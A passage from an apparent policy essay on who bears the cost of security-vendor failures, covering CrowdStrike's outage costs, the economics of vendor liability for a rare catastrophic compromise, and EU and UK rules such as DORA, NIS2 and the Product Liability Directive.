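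CrowdStrike itself has paid fairly little for the outage. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* lists outage costs, after insurance, of $60.1 million in the first financial year after the event and $117.7 million in the second. Another $3.6 million in the following half-year brought the total to about $181 million, or about 3% of the $5.4 billion that Parametrix estimated the largest US companies lost.

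The comparison leaves out the extra products and subscription time that CrowdStrike gave customers to persuade them to stay, and Delta could still win a large sum. CrowdStrike's shares also lost about a third of their value within two weeks, a penalty that gives vendors a good reason to avoid outages. But the shares later recovered, and the company reported record sales.

### Whether the vendor bears the rare loss

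A takeover could cost far more than any vendor can pay. CrowdStrike held about $5 billion in cash in July 2026, which is 2.5% of the $200 billion loss in the example. If a court held a vendor of that size liable for the full loss, the vendor would go bankrupt and its customers would bear the rest.

Suppose the vendor in the example charges each owner $100 a year and would lose $5 billion in a takeover. For simplicity, assume it has no running costs and its contracts protect it from paying for ordinary outages. If the chance of a takeover is 1% a year, the vendor collects $100 million a year and loses $50 million on average, so the business looks profitable. Society as a whole loses $1.6 billion a year on average. An honest vendor could still decide to offer the service based on its own accounts.

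Making vendors pay for all the harm they cause would create the opposite problem. At the original 0.1% risk of takeover, the vendor would lose an average of $300 million a year from outages and takeovers but still collect only $100 million, so it would refuse to offer the service even though the benefits exceed the harms. It could raise its price above $300 and still charge less than the $500 an average owner saves, but few candle shops would pay that much. Vendors can protect small owners for free partly because they don't pay for rare disasters.

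Neuberger's plan includes time-limited protection from liability, because companies that look for flaws may otherwise be sued over the ones they find. That is a reasonable way to encourage honest reporting. If the protection also covered damage from automatic fixes, vendors would have less reason to test those fixes.

### Supervision of critical suppliers

Rules on safety and testing can fill some of the gap, because they apply before a disaster and don't depend on what a vendor can pay. The European Union has gone furthest with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to the financial sector since January 2025. The act lets European authorities supervise technology companies that many banks depend on. The authorities can demand information, inspect a supplier and fine it for refusing to cooperate.

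The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers on 18 November 2025. It named 19 companies, including Microsoft and the cloud divisions of Amazon and Google, but not Cloudflare, Akamai or CrowdStrike. Cloudflare happened to have its worst outage in six years that same day. A separate EU law, the NIS2 Directive, covers edge networks and managed security companies more generally. It requires them to manage their risks and give an early warning of a serious incident within 24 hours.

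Britain has a similar system for finance. Its rules for "critical third parties" have been in place since January 2025, but they bind only suppliers that the Treasury names. A year later the Treasury had named none, and a parliamentary committee urged it to hurry. In November 2025 the government introduced a wider bill to regulate companies that manage other organisations' IT and to let regulators designate critical suppliers in other sectors.

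The EU is also changing liability through its new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. If a defective product injures someone or destroys their private data, for example, they can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The directive doesn't cover a business's lost income, so it would help an injured patient but not the candle shop or an airline.

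None of these rules requires a vendor to show that an AI defender prevents more harm than it risks. But supervisors could obtain figures that vendors don't publish, such as how often agents act wrongly and how many customers a single change can reach. Financial supervisors would ask for them on behalf of banks, which already have security staff and lawyers. The candle shop would benefit only if the vendor made the same improvements for all its customers.
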